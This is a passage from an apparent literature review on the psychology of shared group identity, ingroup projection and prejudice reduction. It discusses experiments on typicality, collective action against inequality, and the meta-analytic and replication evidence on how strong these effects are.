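| High-school teachers | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| West Germans | 3.22 | 4.72 | 1.50 |
| East Germans | 4.72 | 3.92 | -0.80 |

Both kinds of biker and both kinds of teacher saw their own group as the better example, although the chopper bikers' preference was not statistically reliable when tested alone. East Germans did not see themselves as the more typical Germans. They could hardly claim to be, since West Germans were more numerous, richer and more powerful, and had largely dictated the terms of unification. But East Germans thought the gap in typicality was only about half as large as West Germans did. Waldzus and his co-authors concluded that widely accepted facts limit projection, although projection can still distort how people see those facts.

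These comparisons do not show whether people's picture of their own group shapes their picture of the whole. Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel (2005) tested this by having Germans compare themselves with either Italians or the British. Germans seemed more orderly and punctual when compared with Italians, and more easygoing and companionable when compared with the British. Participants' picture of Europeans shifted in the same direction each time. This supports the model because the researchers had changed how Germans saw themselves. However, thinking about punctuality might have affected participants' ratings of any group they were asked about next.

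More recent experiments found a similar pattern in politics. In 2024, Amit, Liviatan and colleagues reported that Israelis associated the nation more with leaders from their own political camp than with leaders from the rival one. Participants were also more likely to falsely remember that the researchers had paired their own camp's leaders with the nation. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

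The reason people project is less clear. Mummendey and Wenzel emphasized the wish to think well of one's group, but the way people store information about groups may be enough to cause projection. People can think of a group through a general picture of its typical member or by recalling particular members. In experiments in *Cognitive Components of Ingroup Projection*, participants saw a group as more typical of the larger group when they knew it through a general picture, even without rivalry between an in-group and an out-group.

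People may also adjust their claims about how typical they are to suit their aims. *The instrumental use of group prototypicality judgments*, which includes a study of 63 Scottish respondents, argues that people who want to leave a larger group play down how typical of it they are. For example, someone who wants Scotland to leave the United Kingdom has little reason to present Scots as model Britons.

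### From typicality to attitudes

Projection matters for intergroup bias only if it makes people think less of the other group. Wenzel and his co-authors pooled 29 tests with 1,842 participants and found that people who saw their own group as relatively more typical had less favourable attitudes to the out-group (r = -0.22). Relative typicality accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in attitudes. The model's supporters ran nearly all of these studies, mostly with Germans, but Wenzel and his co-authors included unpublished studies, so they are less likely to have left out failures.

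The two parts of the score do not contribute equally. Attitudes to the out-group were more favourable when people saw the out-group as typical (r = 0.23), but were almost unrelated to how typical they thought their own group was (r = -0.05). In the German study, East and West Germans placed East Germans equally far from Germans in general and disagreed only about West Germans. Seeing themselves as highly typical may therefore have done little to lower West Germans' opinion of East Germans. In the client-services office, convincing billing staff that quick workers are proper client-services employees would probably help more than convincing them that billing staff are less typical than they think.

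The correlation could also arise because Germans who already like Poles are readier to call Polish traits European. To test the direction, Waldzus and Mummendey asked Germans to argue either that Germans and the British are both typical Europeans or that Germans are more typical. Among the 48 participants in the analysis, those who argued that Germans are more typical showed more bias. This is some evidence that typicality affects attitudes, but arguing that the British are less typical may lower people's opinion of them in other ways.

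The model also predicts that a standard will count against a group only if that group is supposed to meet it. Waldzus and Mummendey (2004), in *Inclusion in a superordinate category, in-group prototypicality, and attitudes towards out-groups*, had Germans judge Germans and Poles with either "Europeans" or "West Europeans" in mind. Those who saw Germans as more typical had worse attitudes to Poles when the larger group was "Europeans" (r = -0.46), but not when it was "West Europeans", which leaves Poles out. A second experiment found the same pattern in single mothers' views of single fathers, with a link when the larger group was "single parents" (r = -0.55) but not when it was "mothers".

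These results support the model's central claim, that sharing a group can lead people to see a difference as a fault. But the two correlations come from samples of only 20 and 30 people. With 20 people, a measured correlation of -0.46 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.75 to -0.02.

Another experiment tested what happens when people think badly of the larger group. Sixty Germans described either good or bad aspects of Europe. Among those who described bad aspects, seeing Germans as more typically European went with better attitudes to Poles (β = 0.44). Among those who described good aspects, it went with worse attitudes, as is usual, but this link was not statistically reliable. A general tendency to favour one's own group would not obviously produce the reversal seen after describing bad aspects, so the reversal is good evidence that the value people place on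 the shared standard matters.

### Making the standard vaguer or more varied

If people project because they think the larger group has one clear prototype, they should project less when they doubt that it has one. *Towards tolerance* (Waldzus, Mummendey and colleagues, 2003) tested two ways of creating this doubt.

In one experiment, 63 Germans rated Europeans on several traits and then saw a graph of ratings that supposedly came from earlier studies. The ratings either nearly matched or differed widely, which suggested that people disagreed about what Europeans were like. Relative in-group prototypicality was lower among participants who saw the disagreement. However, Waldzus (2010), in *Complexity of superordinate self-categories and ingroup projection*, reports that the graph had no effect on people who identified with both Germany and Europe. According to the model, these people are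 the most likely to project, so vagueness seems not to work on the people for whom it would be most useful.

In the other experiment, 88 participants imagined explaining either the unity or the diversity of Europe. Those who described its diversity saw Germans as less typical relative to Poles, and this effect was stronger than that of the graph. Neither experiment improved attitudes to Poles overall. The researchers found only an indirect effect, in which a vaguer or more diverse image of Europe was linked to seeing Germans as relatively less typical, which was in turn linked to better attitudes. Describing diversity did improve attitudes overall in the later research on Germans' views of Italians and the British.

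In a diverse superordinate group, members accept several prototypes, much as a family car, a truck and a racing car are all good examples of a motor vehicle. Waldzus distinguishes this from simply having a mixture of people. An office may employ all sorts of people while those who work there still regard only one sort as proper employees. Waldzus also suggests basing the standard on few criteria. If German citizenship is all it takes to be a typical German, nobody can fall short because of religion or ancestry. Researchers have rarely tested this idea.

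Stressing diversity can also increase bias between groups. In *When does activating diversity alleviate, when does it increase intergroup bias?*, Steffens, Reese and colleagues (2017) suspected that stressing diversity would threaten people who see their own group as the obvious model for the whole, and tested this in three experiments.

In the first study, 98 heterosexual male students listed groups of men while thinking either of the "dynamic male image", which was meant to bring diversity to mind, or of "traditional manhood". The researchers then measured whether participants felt that women and other men threatened their idea of manhood. Thinking about diversity increased this sense of threat among participants who saw heterosexual men as much more typical than gay men, and reduced it among those who saw a smaller difference.

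The second experiment measured attitudes more fully, in 77 heterosexual high-school students. They first rated how typical heterosexual and gay or lesbian classmates were of their own sex, then described boys or girls either "in all their diversity" or as they typically are. Among students who saw heterosexuals as especially typical, attitudes to gay or lesbian classmates were about 0.9 points worse on a seven-point scale when they had described diversity rather than what is typical. Among those who saw a smaller difference, attitudes were about 0.7 points better when they had described diversity, but that result could easily be due to chance. The students who described diversity did not report seeing their peers as reliably more varied, so it is hard to say what the exercise changed.

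The third experiment, with 171 American participants, varied how typical the in-group seemed by changing the larger group. Participants saw Americans as highly typical of North America but not of the world. Thinking about the diversity of North America increased measured threat, while thinking about the diversity of the world did not. But the only measure of threat was agreement that the United States should have the most important voice in international politics, which people can believe without feeling threatened. Describing diversity also had no direct effect on attitudes to people from other countries.

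The evidence for a backlash is therefore suggestive but not strong. Steffens and her co-authors also mention an unpublished experiment with 143 participants that had the same results as the second experiment, and similar findings among death metal fans. If they are right, a short exercise about diversity may work least well on the people who are surest that their own group is the standard. Longer programmes may work better. In one diversity training course, participants came to see adults as more varied, and their sexism fell as a result.

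### Humans and citizens of the world

Humanity is an attractive shared identity because it includes everyone. But if people project their own group's traits onto it, they may see outsiders as less typical human beings. Earlier studies found signs of this. People tended to judge their own group's traits as more human than those of other groups. Citizens of a rich country saw people from rich countries as more typical of the world's population than people from poorer ones. Those who held this view more strongly were less willing to act against global inequality.

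Carmona, Guerra, Dovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories*, expected the same in how people see migrants. In their first study, 168 people from 25 countries named three traits that set their compatriots apart from migrants and three that set migrants apart from their compatriots. They then rated how well each trait fitted "citizens of the world" and "humans". The average relative in-group prototypicality was -0.62 for "citizens of the world", which means participants saw migrants as more typical of that category than their compatriots. For "humans" it was -0.09, which was not reliably different from zero.

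In the second study, 224 people from 36 countries watched a short video about identifying with citizens of the world, with humans or, for comparison, with daughters and sons. They then directly rated how typical their compatriots and migrants were of that group. The averages were 0.00 for citizens of the world and -0.12 for humans, and neither differed reliably from zero.

Migrants have lived in more than one country, so they unsurprisingly seem typical citizens of the world. Similarly, East Germans accepted that West Germans were the more typical Germans. But having lived in more than one country doesn't explain the result for "humans". In the second study, participants may have been unwilling to say openly that migrants are less typical humans, but the first study used an indirect measure and found no projection either.

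The studies are good evidence that projection onto humanity is not inevitable, but they cannot rule it out altogether, because the researchers did not ask migrants for their own ratings. If migrants had rated themselves as clearly the more typical humans, the two groups would still have disagreed in the way the model predicts.

The results for helping also give the projection model little support. In the first study, people who identified more with humans were more willing to help migrants. After the researchers controlled for politics, national identity and general altruism, people who saw their compatriots as the more typical humans were slightly more willing to help, not less (β = 0.18). This link weakened when the analysis also included identification with humanity. In the second study, watching the video about humans did not reliably change the kind of help people offered, so the first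 study's link between human identity and helping may not be causal.

### Where the two models disagree

Gaertner, Dovidio and their colleagues have accepted much of the argument. Dovidio and colleagues use projection to explain the White students' reactions at Colgate, and they note that majorities project more than minorities do. In 2005, Gaertner, Dovidio and others added that the effect of a dual identity may depend on which level people focus on. The shared identity should help if people mainly see one group with two parts, but it may intensify the rivalry if they mainly see two rivals inside one group.

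The models still make opposite predictions about people who are strongly attached to both groups. Gaertner and Dovidio expect a dual identity to improve attitudes to the other subgroup, while Mummendey and Wenzel expect it to worsen those attitudes by increasing projection. In 2003, Wenzel, Mummendey and colleagues found that people who identified strongly with both groups projected most. These were surveys, so in a later experiment Waldzus and two colleagues used fake physiological readings to tell 40 biology students how strongly they identified with biologists and with natural scientists. Students told they identified strongly with both projected more than the others.

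That experiment supports only half of the prediction. Students who projected more had slightly better attitudes to the other group, rather than worse ones (r = 0.12), but the sample was so small that this estimate is very imprecise. By contrast, Hornsey and Hogg, and Crisp and colleagues, measured bias directly and found the least bias when people had both identities in mind.

Part of the disagreement may come from the kinds of groups each side studied. Wenzel and his co-authors think that projection needs a larger group that fully contains both subgroups. In a 2004 study, chemistry students comparing themselves with biology students projected strongly when the larger group was students of the natural sciences. They did not project reliably when the larger group was students of the University of Jena, which includes only some of the world's chemists and biologists. Hornsey and Hogg's students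 also shared only a university, so the projection model would predict little disagreement over which subgroup sets the university's standard. But the model also does not explain why bias was highest when those students thought only about the university. A threat to their distinctness would explain this.

The wording of questions about dual identity also matters. In the high-school survey, Gaertner and colleagues described it as "different groups on the same team". Team members usually have different roles, and no single role stands for the whole. Students who agreed may have been describing the kind of diverse shared group that the projection model recommends, so both models can explain why they showed less bias.

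Overall, the evidence favours Gaertner and Dovidio's view that a dual identity can reduce bias, and Mummendey and Wenzel's account of one reason it sometimes fails. Even if the pooled correlation of -0.22 were entirely causal, a one-standard-deviation rise in relative in-group prototypicality, which is fairly large, would make attitudes to the out-group less favourable by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Projection therefore seems more likely to reduce the benefits of a shared identity than to reverse them, except where one subgroup has a strong claim to be the standard and feels that claim is weakening.

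Researchers are still testing the models against each other. *European identity's effect on immigration attitudes* (Curtis, 2024) compares their predictions about whether feeling European makes people friendlier to immigrants. The answer may depend on which immigrants people have in mind. A Polish worker in Germany is a fellow European and can look like a poor example of one, while a Syrian refugee may fall outside the group altogether. Waldzus and Mummendey's experiments suggest that projection would worsen attitudes toward the Polish worker but not toward the refugee, who would also miss out on any goodwill toward fellow Europeans.

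## Shared identity and willingness to challenge unfair treatment

In most of the research described so far, warmer feelings between groups count as a success, but two groups can like each other while one keeps most of the money and power. Critics argue that a shared identity can help preserve this inequality, because members of the disadvantaged group notice unfairness less and members of the advantaged group see no need to act.

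Suppose the merged client-services office pays support staff less than billing staff for the same work. Support staff could sign a petition or protest together, which psychologists call collective action. Cocco's *The Role of Intergroup Contact, Common Ingroup Identity and Morality* describes a leading model in which people act collectively when they identify with the disadvantaged group, think it is treated unfairly and believe that acting together can work. A support worker who thinks only of "client services" has less reason to compare support's pay with billing's, and a billing clerk who thinks the same way may never find out about the gap.

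*Social Harmony versus Social Change?* (Dovidio, 2010) presents Stephen Wright and Micah Lubensky's comparison of prejudice reduction and collective action. Efforts to reduce prejudice encourage people to identify less with their subgroup, pay little attention to inequality and think well of the other group. Collective action tends to require the opposite of all three. The model's developers accept much of this. *Included but invisible?* (Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, 2016) argues that policies stressing what groups have in common can hinder efforts to reduce inequality, and that some people may stress commonality for that purpose.

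### Expecting a fair share

In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested the objection with an experiment and a survey. Each session of the experiment had two groups of three students. The researchers put one group in charge of dividing ten course credits between the two groups at the end of the session. The groups first talked to each other, either about what they had in common or about their differences.

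Students in the disadvantaged groups expected fairer treatment if they had talked about commonalities. They were too optimistic, because the advantaged groups favoured themselves regardless of the topic, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, also titled *The Irony of Harmony*.

Dovidio reports that talking about commonalities instead of differences raised the disadvantaged students' expectations of fairness by 0.67 points in total. It improved their attitudes to the advantaged group by 0.76 points, and each point of better attitude went with expectations 0.67 points higher, an indirect effect of about 0.51. It also lowered their attention to the inequality by 0.87 points, and each point of lower attention went with expectations 0.21 points higher, an indirect effect of about 0.18. Together, these account for essentially the whole effect. The students therefore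 seem to have expected fairness mainly because they liked the other group, and only partly because they paid less attention to the inequality. As in the earlier mediation analyses, the order could be reversed, since students may have liked the other group because they expected a fair share.

The advantaged students' behaviour is a problem for the common in-group identity model. One possible explanation is that talking about what they have in common is not enough to give people a shared identity. Another is that the credits were worth something to the students who gave them up, and a shared label often does little to make people generous when they have to give up something they value.

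The experiment compared the two conversations only with each other, so it can't show whether talking about commonalities made students more trusting or talking about differences made them warier. It also measured what the disadvantaged students expected, but not whether they would have protested.

The survey came closer to measuring protest. Saguy and colleagues asked Israeli Arabs how many Jewish friends they had, how fair they thought Jews were towards Arabs, and whether they supported changes that would make the two groups more equal. Those with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported change less. Dovidio reports a similar analysis of answers from Muslims in India. No link in either analysis was stronger than 0.39, so an effect that passes through two links is probably weak. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because Arabs who care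 less about political change may find it easier to make Jewish friends.

In *Power in History*, Phillip Hammack and Andrew Pilecki studied conversations about history between Israeli and Palestinian teenagers in an existing contact programme. They randomly assigned the teenagers to either sessions meant to build a common identity or confrontational sessions meant to raise awareness of the groups' identities and strengthen the weaker side. In the common-identity sessions, the conversations reproduced the unequal power of the two sides.

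### Appeals to humanity and to the nation

People who try to reconcile the victims and perpetrators of past atrocities often appeal to their common humanity. In an experiment with 109 participants, Greenaway, Quinn and Louis (2011), in *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action*, compared this appeal with one that kept the two groups separate. Members of the victim group who read about common humanity forgave the perpetrators more but were less willing to take collective action. Both changes were linked to weaker identification with the victim group. Because the two changes were independent of each other, forgiveness does not seem to have made people less willing to act, and it may be possible to encourage forgiveness without discouraging collective action.

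The result did not replicate in a different group. In *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action*, Uluğ, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with Alevis, a religious minority found mainly in Turkey. Katharine Greenaway, who led the 2011 study, was one of the researchers. The experiments had 222, 164 and 183 participants, each more than the original, and the appeal did not change forgiveness or willingness to act in any of them.

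In the first of these experiments, the appeal also failed to make participants think more in terms of common humanity, so the experiment could hardly test the effect of such thinking. Alevis described their own community's norms as humanist and peaceful, and a reminder may do little for people who already think this way. The third experiment did not support this explanation, since participants' view of those norms made no difference to the effect. For now, the claim that appeals to humanity pacify victims depends mostly on one fairly small experiment.

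The evidence about national identity is somewhat stronger. *Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members* (Ufkes, Calcagno and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with Black and Latino Americans. Participants led to think of themselves as Americans were less willing to take collective action than those led to think of their separate ethnic or racial groups. They were also less angry on their group's behalf and had less faith that the group could change anything. In the second experiment, they also recognized less inequality in society.

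Better information about inequality would not restore people's faith in their group's ability to act. A support worker could know exactly how large the pay gap is and still do nothing if "support staff" no longer seems like a group that could change it.

*Identity and collective action among European Kurds* (Ufkes, Dovidio and Tel) found that Kurds in Europe were more willing to act if they identified strongly as Kurdish, and less willing if they identified strongly as European. The link with European identity appeared mainly when participants had in mind disadvantage built into society's institutions (structural disadvantage). If this pattern is general, a shared identity discourages action most where individuals can do least on their own.

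### What members of the advantaged group notice

A shared identity could make up for some of this if it made the advantaged group more willing to object to unfair treatment. *Whites' perceptions of discrimination against Blacks* (Banfield and Dovidio, 2013) tested this in three experiments with White Americans. In the first, participants who thought of Black and White people as Americans were less likely to recognize subtle discrimination against a Black person than those who thought of them as separate racial groups. In the second, a common identity again made participants less likely to recognize subtle discrimination, but not blatant discrimination.

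This fits the idea that a common identity changes how people interpret ambiguous events. If a manager passes over a Black applicant with a slightly uneven record, an observer who isn't thinking about race will probably look for an explanation in the record. The same observer would still notice if the manager used a racial insult. Much present-day discrimination is subtle, so a common identity could lead people to miss a lot of it even if they still notice the blatant kind.

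In the first experiment, however, a common identity made White participants more likely to recognize subtle discrimination when there was an external threat. They may have cared more about the treatment of a fellow American when Americans were in danger. This reversal was found in one experiment and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

White participants recognized blatant discrimination whether or not they had a common identity in mind. But recognizing it did not always lead to action, and a common identity did not make them more willing to protest.

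In contrast, Kunst et al. found in five studies on immigrants that majority members with a stronger common identity gave more support to integration, including by donating money and volunteering, and that this was linked to lower racism. The two sets of results are compatible if a shared identity makes people readier to help than to protest. Protesting against discrimination usually means accepting that one's own group has treated people badly, but someone can donate to a language course and feel generous without accepting this.

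### Keeping goodwill and protest together

Dovidio and others have answered the objection by citing dual identity, which lets people claim full membership and still point out unfair treatment. In the office, "support staff are part of client services too" is both a friendly statement and an argument for equal pay.

Glasford and Dovidio (2011), in *E pluribus unum*, compared dual and common identities among members of racial and ethnic minorities. Participants with a dual identity were more willing to have contact with the majority and more motivated to seek social change than those with only a common identity. Their willingness to have contact was linked to a sense of shared values, and their motivation for change was linked to being less optimistic about future relations between the groups. A dual identity may therefore keep people ready to act partly by stopping them from assuming that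 things will improve anyway, the mistake the disadvantaged students made about the course credits.

Later experiments mostly support this reply. Ufkes and colleagues found that Black and Latino participants who had both identities in mind were no less willing to act than those who thought only of their ethnic or racial group. In Banfield and Dovidio's third experiment, a dual identity made White participants more willing to protest against blatant discrimination, whereas a common identity had not.

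A minority that insists on a dual identity may stay more willing to protest but lose some of the majority's everyday help. In the last two of their five studies, Kunst and colleagues found that a common identity motivated majority members to support integration but a dual identity did not. The White students at Colgate also gave much less help after a Black student described a dual identity.

What members of the advantaged group say about the inequality may matter as much as which identity people have in mind. Saguy and colleagues recommended meetings that cover both what the groups share and what is unjust between them. Julia Becker and colleagues supported this with an experiment, published in 2013, in which friendly contact made disadvantaged participants more willing to act when the advantaged person acknowledged that the inequality was illegitimate. A friendly billing clerk who tells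 support staff that they deserve the same pay is unlikely to make them complacent.

### The pooled evidence on contact

Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies of whether contact with an advantaged group makes disadvantaged people less likely to seek change. The studies covered 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance.

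| Outcome | Average correlation with contact | 95% interval | Studies expected to find a positive correlation | Correlation with positive contact, controlling for negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | -0.07 | -0.10 to -0.04 | 31% | -0.05 |
| Collective action | -0.06 | -0.13 to 0.02 | 36% | 0.00 |
| Support for policies to reduce inequality | -0.07 | -0.14 to 0.00 | 25% | 0.03 |

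The average correlations are in the direction that critics predicted, but very small. If half the people in a disadvantaged group had a lot of contact and half perceived a lot of injustice, a correlation of -0.07 would mean that about 46.5 per cent of those with a lot of contact perceived a lot of injustice, compared with 53.5 per cent of the others. The correlation between contact and prejudice in minority groups is more than twice as strong, at -0.18. When Reimer and Sengupta looked only at direct, friendly contact among adults, which is what the critics had in mind, the correlation with perceived injustice was stronger, at -0.13.

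The last column of the table suggests another explanation. People who have more good experiences with the advantaged group tend to have fewer bad ones, and people with fewer bad experiences tend to perceive less injustice and be less ready to act. Once Reimer and Sengupta accounted for bad experiences, good experiences had no clear link with any of the three outcomes. People who report a lot of friendly contact may simply have met less open hostility, rather than been distracted from injustice, in which case some of them would be right to report less discrimination. The data cannot settle this, because 126 of the 140 samples came from surveys that people answered only once, and just two came from experiments.

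These results are only indirect evidence about shared identity. The studies measured things like the number of friends a person had in the other group, and people can be friends without seeing the two groups as one. A Palestinian with several Jewish friends may think of them as individuals, or as Jews they like. If only some contact creates a shared identity, an average over all contact could hide a larger effect of that identity. Contact might also reduce protest for reasons unrelated to identity. Cocco notes that researchers who study contact have rarely examined how a common identity relates to collective action.

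The two American surveys published in August 2026 did measure identity, and they questioned the same people three times over several weeks. Bu (2026), in *Superordinate Identities and Minority Solidarity*, reports that of 988 Asian Americans, those who identified more strongly as American gave somewhat less support to policies that benefit minorities (correlations between -0.12 and -0.23). Latino participants showed a similar pattern, but for Black participants the link appeared on only one question. A rise in a person's American identity did not reliably predict a later fall in support. This counts against the idea that ordinary changes in national identity make people less political, although both identities and opinions barely changed over such a short period.

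Identifying as a "person of color" was correlated with more support for the policies (r = 0.30 to 0.47 among Asian Americans). This is also a superordinate identity, since it joins Asian, Black and Latino people in one group, but it excludes White people, so its members can still compare their treatment with that of the dominant group. Political ideology may explain part of the difference, because people on the left may be more likely both to call themselves people of color and to support these policies. But if the difference is real, a shared identity does not always weaken protest. Whether it does depends partly on whether it includes the group that people would be protesting against.

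## What reviews and replications say about the strength of the evidence

Nobody appears to have done a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one average, of the model's central claim that a shared identity reduces bias. Reimer and Sengupta pooled 98 studies of contact, and several meta-analyses cover ways of reducing prejudice in general.

### The closest available average

*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviews 418 randomized experiments from 2007 to 2019. In 59 of them, researchers used social categorization, which means they tried to change how participants divided people into groups or how they saw the groups. On average, these experiments reduced prejudice by 0.37 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and expressing results in this unit allows comparison across different scales. When Americans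 rate their feelings towards Black people from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is about 21 points, so an effect of 0.37 would make the average rating about 8 points warmer.

The 59 experiments tested different approaches, so their combined result does not isolate the effect of shared identity. In some, participants thought about what the two groups had in common. In others, they read about out-group members who did not fit the stereotype, or learned how varied the out-group was. The last two approaches could reduce prejudice without making anyone feel part of a larger group. The collection also starts too late to include the experiments of 1989 and 1990, and it leaves out prejudice between political parties, so Levendusky's experiment would not have qualified.

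### Small experiments and large effects

Paluck and colleagues sorted the experiments by how many participants received the treatment.

| Participants who received the treatment | Number of experiments | Average reduction in prejudice (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 |
| 26 to 34 | 74 | 0.42 |
| 35 to 48 | 75 | 0.37 |
| 49 to 77 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 |

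Small and large experiments should find about the same average effect if researchers publish all of them. But journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small experiment has to find a large effect to reach significance. In a simple comparison of two groups of 25, the difference has to be at least 0.57 standard deviations. If experiments that find smaller differences are not published, the published ones will average more than 0.57 whatever the true effect is. The average of 0.61 in the smallest experiments is about what this selection would produce.

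Small experiments might also show larger effects because researchers can treat a few people more intensively. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect also drops among brief, cheap treatments, from 0.35 overall to 0.16 in the largest experiments. When Paluck and colleagues extended the trend to an imaginary experiment of unlimited size, the predicted effect was close to zero. This prediction seems too pessimistic, since it goes beyond the data and the effect in the large experiments was still 0.19.

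Social categorization seems to hold up better than most approaches, with an average effect of 0.31 in the large experiments. But that average comes from only five experiments, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.60. The effect was also twice as large in the laboratory (0.44) as online (0.22). This may be because meeting people in person works better, or because the laboratory results are more inflated.

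Most of the 418 experiments also provide little evidence about whether change lasts. About three quarters tested a brief, cheap treatment. Researchers measured prejudice a day or more later in only 8 per cent of those, and waited a month in 1 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the 418 used college students, and only 7 per cent of the outcomes measured were behaviours.

Other meta-analyses give similar averages. *Improving outgroup attitudes in schools* (Ülger, Dette-Hagenmeyer and colleagues, including Gaertner, 2018) found an average effect of 0.36 across 50 studies of school programmes. *Preventing prejudice and improving intergroup attitudes* (2014) found an average of 0.30 for children and adolescents, and *What reduces prejudice in the real world?* found 0.37 for recent field experiments. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because averaging published results cannot make up for the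 unpublished ones.

The school reviews also give no particular reason to credit shared identity with improving attitudes. In the 2014 review, direct contact and empathy training had the strongest effects. Ülger and colleagues found that programmes improved attitudes when researchers ran them, but found no evidence of improvement when teachers ran them, as most schools would need them to.

### How the estimate for contact shrank

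The evidence on contact between groups and prejudice looked weaker when reviewers applied stricter criteria. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that contact was associated with prejudice 0.43 standard deviations lower, but only 5 per cent of those studies were experiments. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a 2019 review by Paluck and two colleagues, included only experiments that measured outcomes at least a day after contact began. They found 27, with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations but signs of publication bias, and concluded that it was still unsettled whether contact reduces prejudice.

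In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) tried to avoid the bias by searching three public registries for experiments that researchers had registered in advance, then looking for the results whether or not a journal had published them. Lowe counted only the outcomes registered as the main ones, so researchers could not swap in whichever outcome looked best. This left 41 experiments with 39,623 participants. In the 25 that isolated contact from other activities, the average effect was 0.08.

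An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small. If half of the people without contact would choose an out-group member as a partner, about 54 per cent of those with contact would do so. On the 100-point scale of feelings towards Black people, the effect is less than 2 points.

The fall is partly due to reviewers including different experiments and partly due to how they count outcomes. For the 13 studies that Lowe's collection shares with a 2024 meta-analysis by Clochard, Clochard calculated an average of 0.12, while Lowe's rules gave 0.04. Some bias may remain because Lowe could not find results for 12 of the 53 eligible experiments.

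If the true effect of a shared identity were also about 0.08, an experiment would need roughly 2,450 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 25 people in each, fewer than one experiment in 20 would find a significant reduction in bias, and those that did would overstate the effect at least sevenfold. Even the 1989 experiment had only 120 students in each condition, and many later tests were much smaller.

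The true effect of a shared identity may well be larger than 0.08. Most of the experiments on it measured bias minutes after changing how people saw the groups, while Lowe's collection includes many field experiments with delayed measures. Contact also does not always create a shared identity. The 0.08 therefore shows how far a published average can fall, but it is not an estimate for the model.

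Some contact experiments come close to testing the model's ideas. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned military recruits to share rooms during eight weeks of boot camp, where they had equal rank and common goals. Living with ethnic-minority soldiers improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but did not change their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live.

A camp for Hindu and Muslim boys in India had more encouraging results. Ghosh, Lowe and others randomly assigned 412 boys to a two-week mixed camp or a control group. The camp improved relations by 0.15 standard deviations among Hindus and 0.10 among Muslims, and friendships between the groups were still more common a year later. Having more teammates from the other religion made no difference overall. The researchers found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive Indian nationalism had helped, but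 little that singing and dancing together had. The model would predict this, although the lectures were one part of a long programme.

Lowe also found that effects on attitudes to the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on attitudes to the people participants had met. In Iraq, for example, playing on a mixed team seems to have changed how Christian footballers behaved on the pitch but little else. Six months later, they were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event.

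### Attempts to repeat the experiments

There appears to be no preregistered, direct replication of the 1989 winter survival experiment or its 1990 follow-up, though one may exist without being widely known. A direct replication repeats the original method as closely as possible. *Has this study been replicated?* is the entry page to an atlas of more than 4,400 findings and the attempts to repeat them. FORRT, the network for reproducible research that runs the page, warns that the atlas is incomplete.

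Gaertner, Dovidio and their colleagues tested the basic idea many times with new tasks and groups. This variety is useful because a result that appears only with one survival puzzle would be of little interest. But when a new version fails, researchers can blame the changes they made and leave the study unpublished, so a series of published successes is weaker evidence than it seems.

Replications of related work have had mixed results. FORRT's *On Positive Psychological Outcomes* lists a successful 2025 replication of research on what helps groups with a history of conflict forgive each other. FORRT's *Social Identity and Preferences* lists a failed 2026 replication of a 2010 study of how social identities affect preferences.

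The most worrying case for the model is imagined contact, in which people spend a few minutes picturing a friendly meeting with an out-group member. Like many tests of shared identity, it is a short mental exercise that researchers have tried mostly on students. One of the classic experiments found an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, but when many laboratories repeated it together, the average was 0.10. The failures to repeat two findings on shared identity, the July 4th result and the effect of appeals to common humanity, fit the same pattern.

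### Contradictory results

Zhu and colleagues suggest that findings may contradict each other because of differences in the individuals, the groups, the situation, or how researchers bring about recategorization. For example, people may respond differently if they already see the groups as similar, or if one group is larger or has higher status. When a common identity reduces helping, Zhu and colleagues attribute the reduction to a sense of superiority. They also cite a 2020 paper by Brochu, Banfield and Dovidio, which concluded that a common identity reduces bias against heavier people only when weight discrimination is salient.

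Any of these reasons could be right, but a theory with enough exceptions can explain every result after the fact. Exceptions are also much harder to test than average effects. Paluck and colleagues estimate that researchers need roughly 16 times as much data to study an interaction between two factors as to study one factor well. Several of the model's later claims involve such interactions, including the claim that a one-group identity backfires mainly among people strongly attached to their subgroup. Researchers have usually tested these claims with a few dozen to a few hundred people. Some of the contradictions, including the reversals between American and Portuguese results, may therefore be due to chance, and new explanations for them may be premature.

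### How well each claim is supported

These are the main claims about human groups, with the best supported first.

1. People favour their own group, even when it is new and arbitrary. Mullen, Brown and Smith (1992), in *Ingroup bias as a function of salience, relevance, and status*, pooled 137 tests and found a moderate average effect. This is the model's starting point, and rival theories share it.

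2. People who come to see two groups as one show less bias towards each other, at least for a while. Experiments with temporary groups, football fans and partisans support this, and the megastudy did so with a very large sample. The usual effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggest.

3. Cooperation reduces bias partly by making people feel like one group. Cooperation does seem to help. *Building Bridges in Diverse Societies* gives an average effect of 0.33 for cooperative learning in 18 field experiments. The 1990 experiment supports the role of shared identity, but most of the other evidence for it is correlational.

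4. A dual identity avoids the backlash that a one-group identity can provoke in people who value their subgroup. Two research teams found this in separate sets of experiments, though mostly with students, and majorities sometimes react badly when a minority member expresses a dual identity.

5. A shared identity reduces bias mainly by raising people's opinion of the out-group. The ratings from 1989 and 1990 fit this claim, but in the poster experiment people also gave less help to their own group.

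6. A one-group identity makes disadvantaged people less willing to protest. Ufkes and colleagues found this in two experiments on American identity, but Bu found no consistent effect over time, and the similar claim about common humanity failed to replicate.

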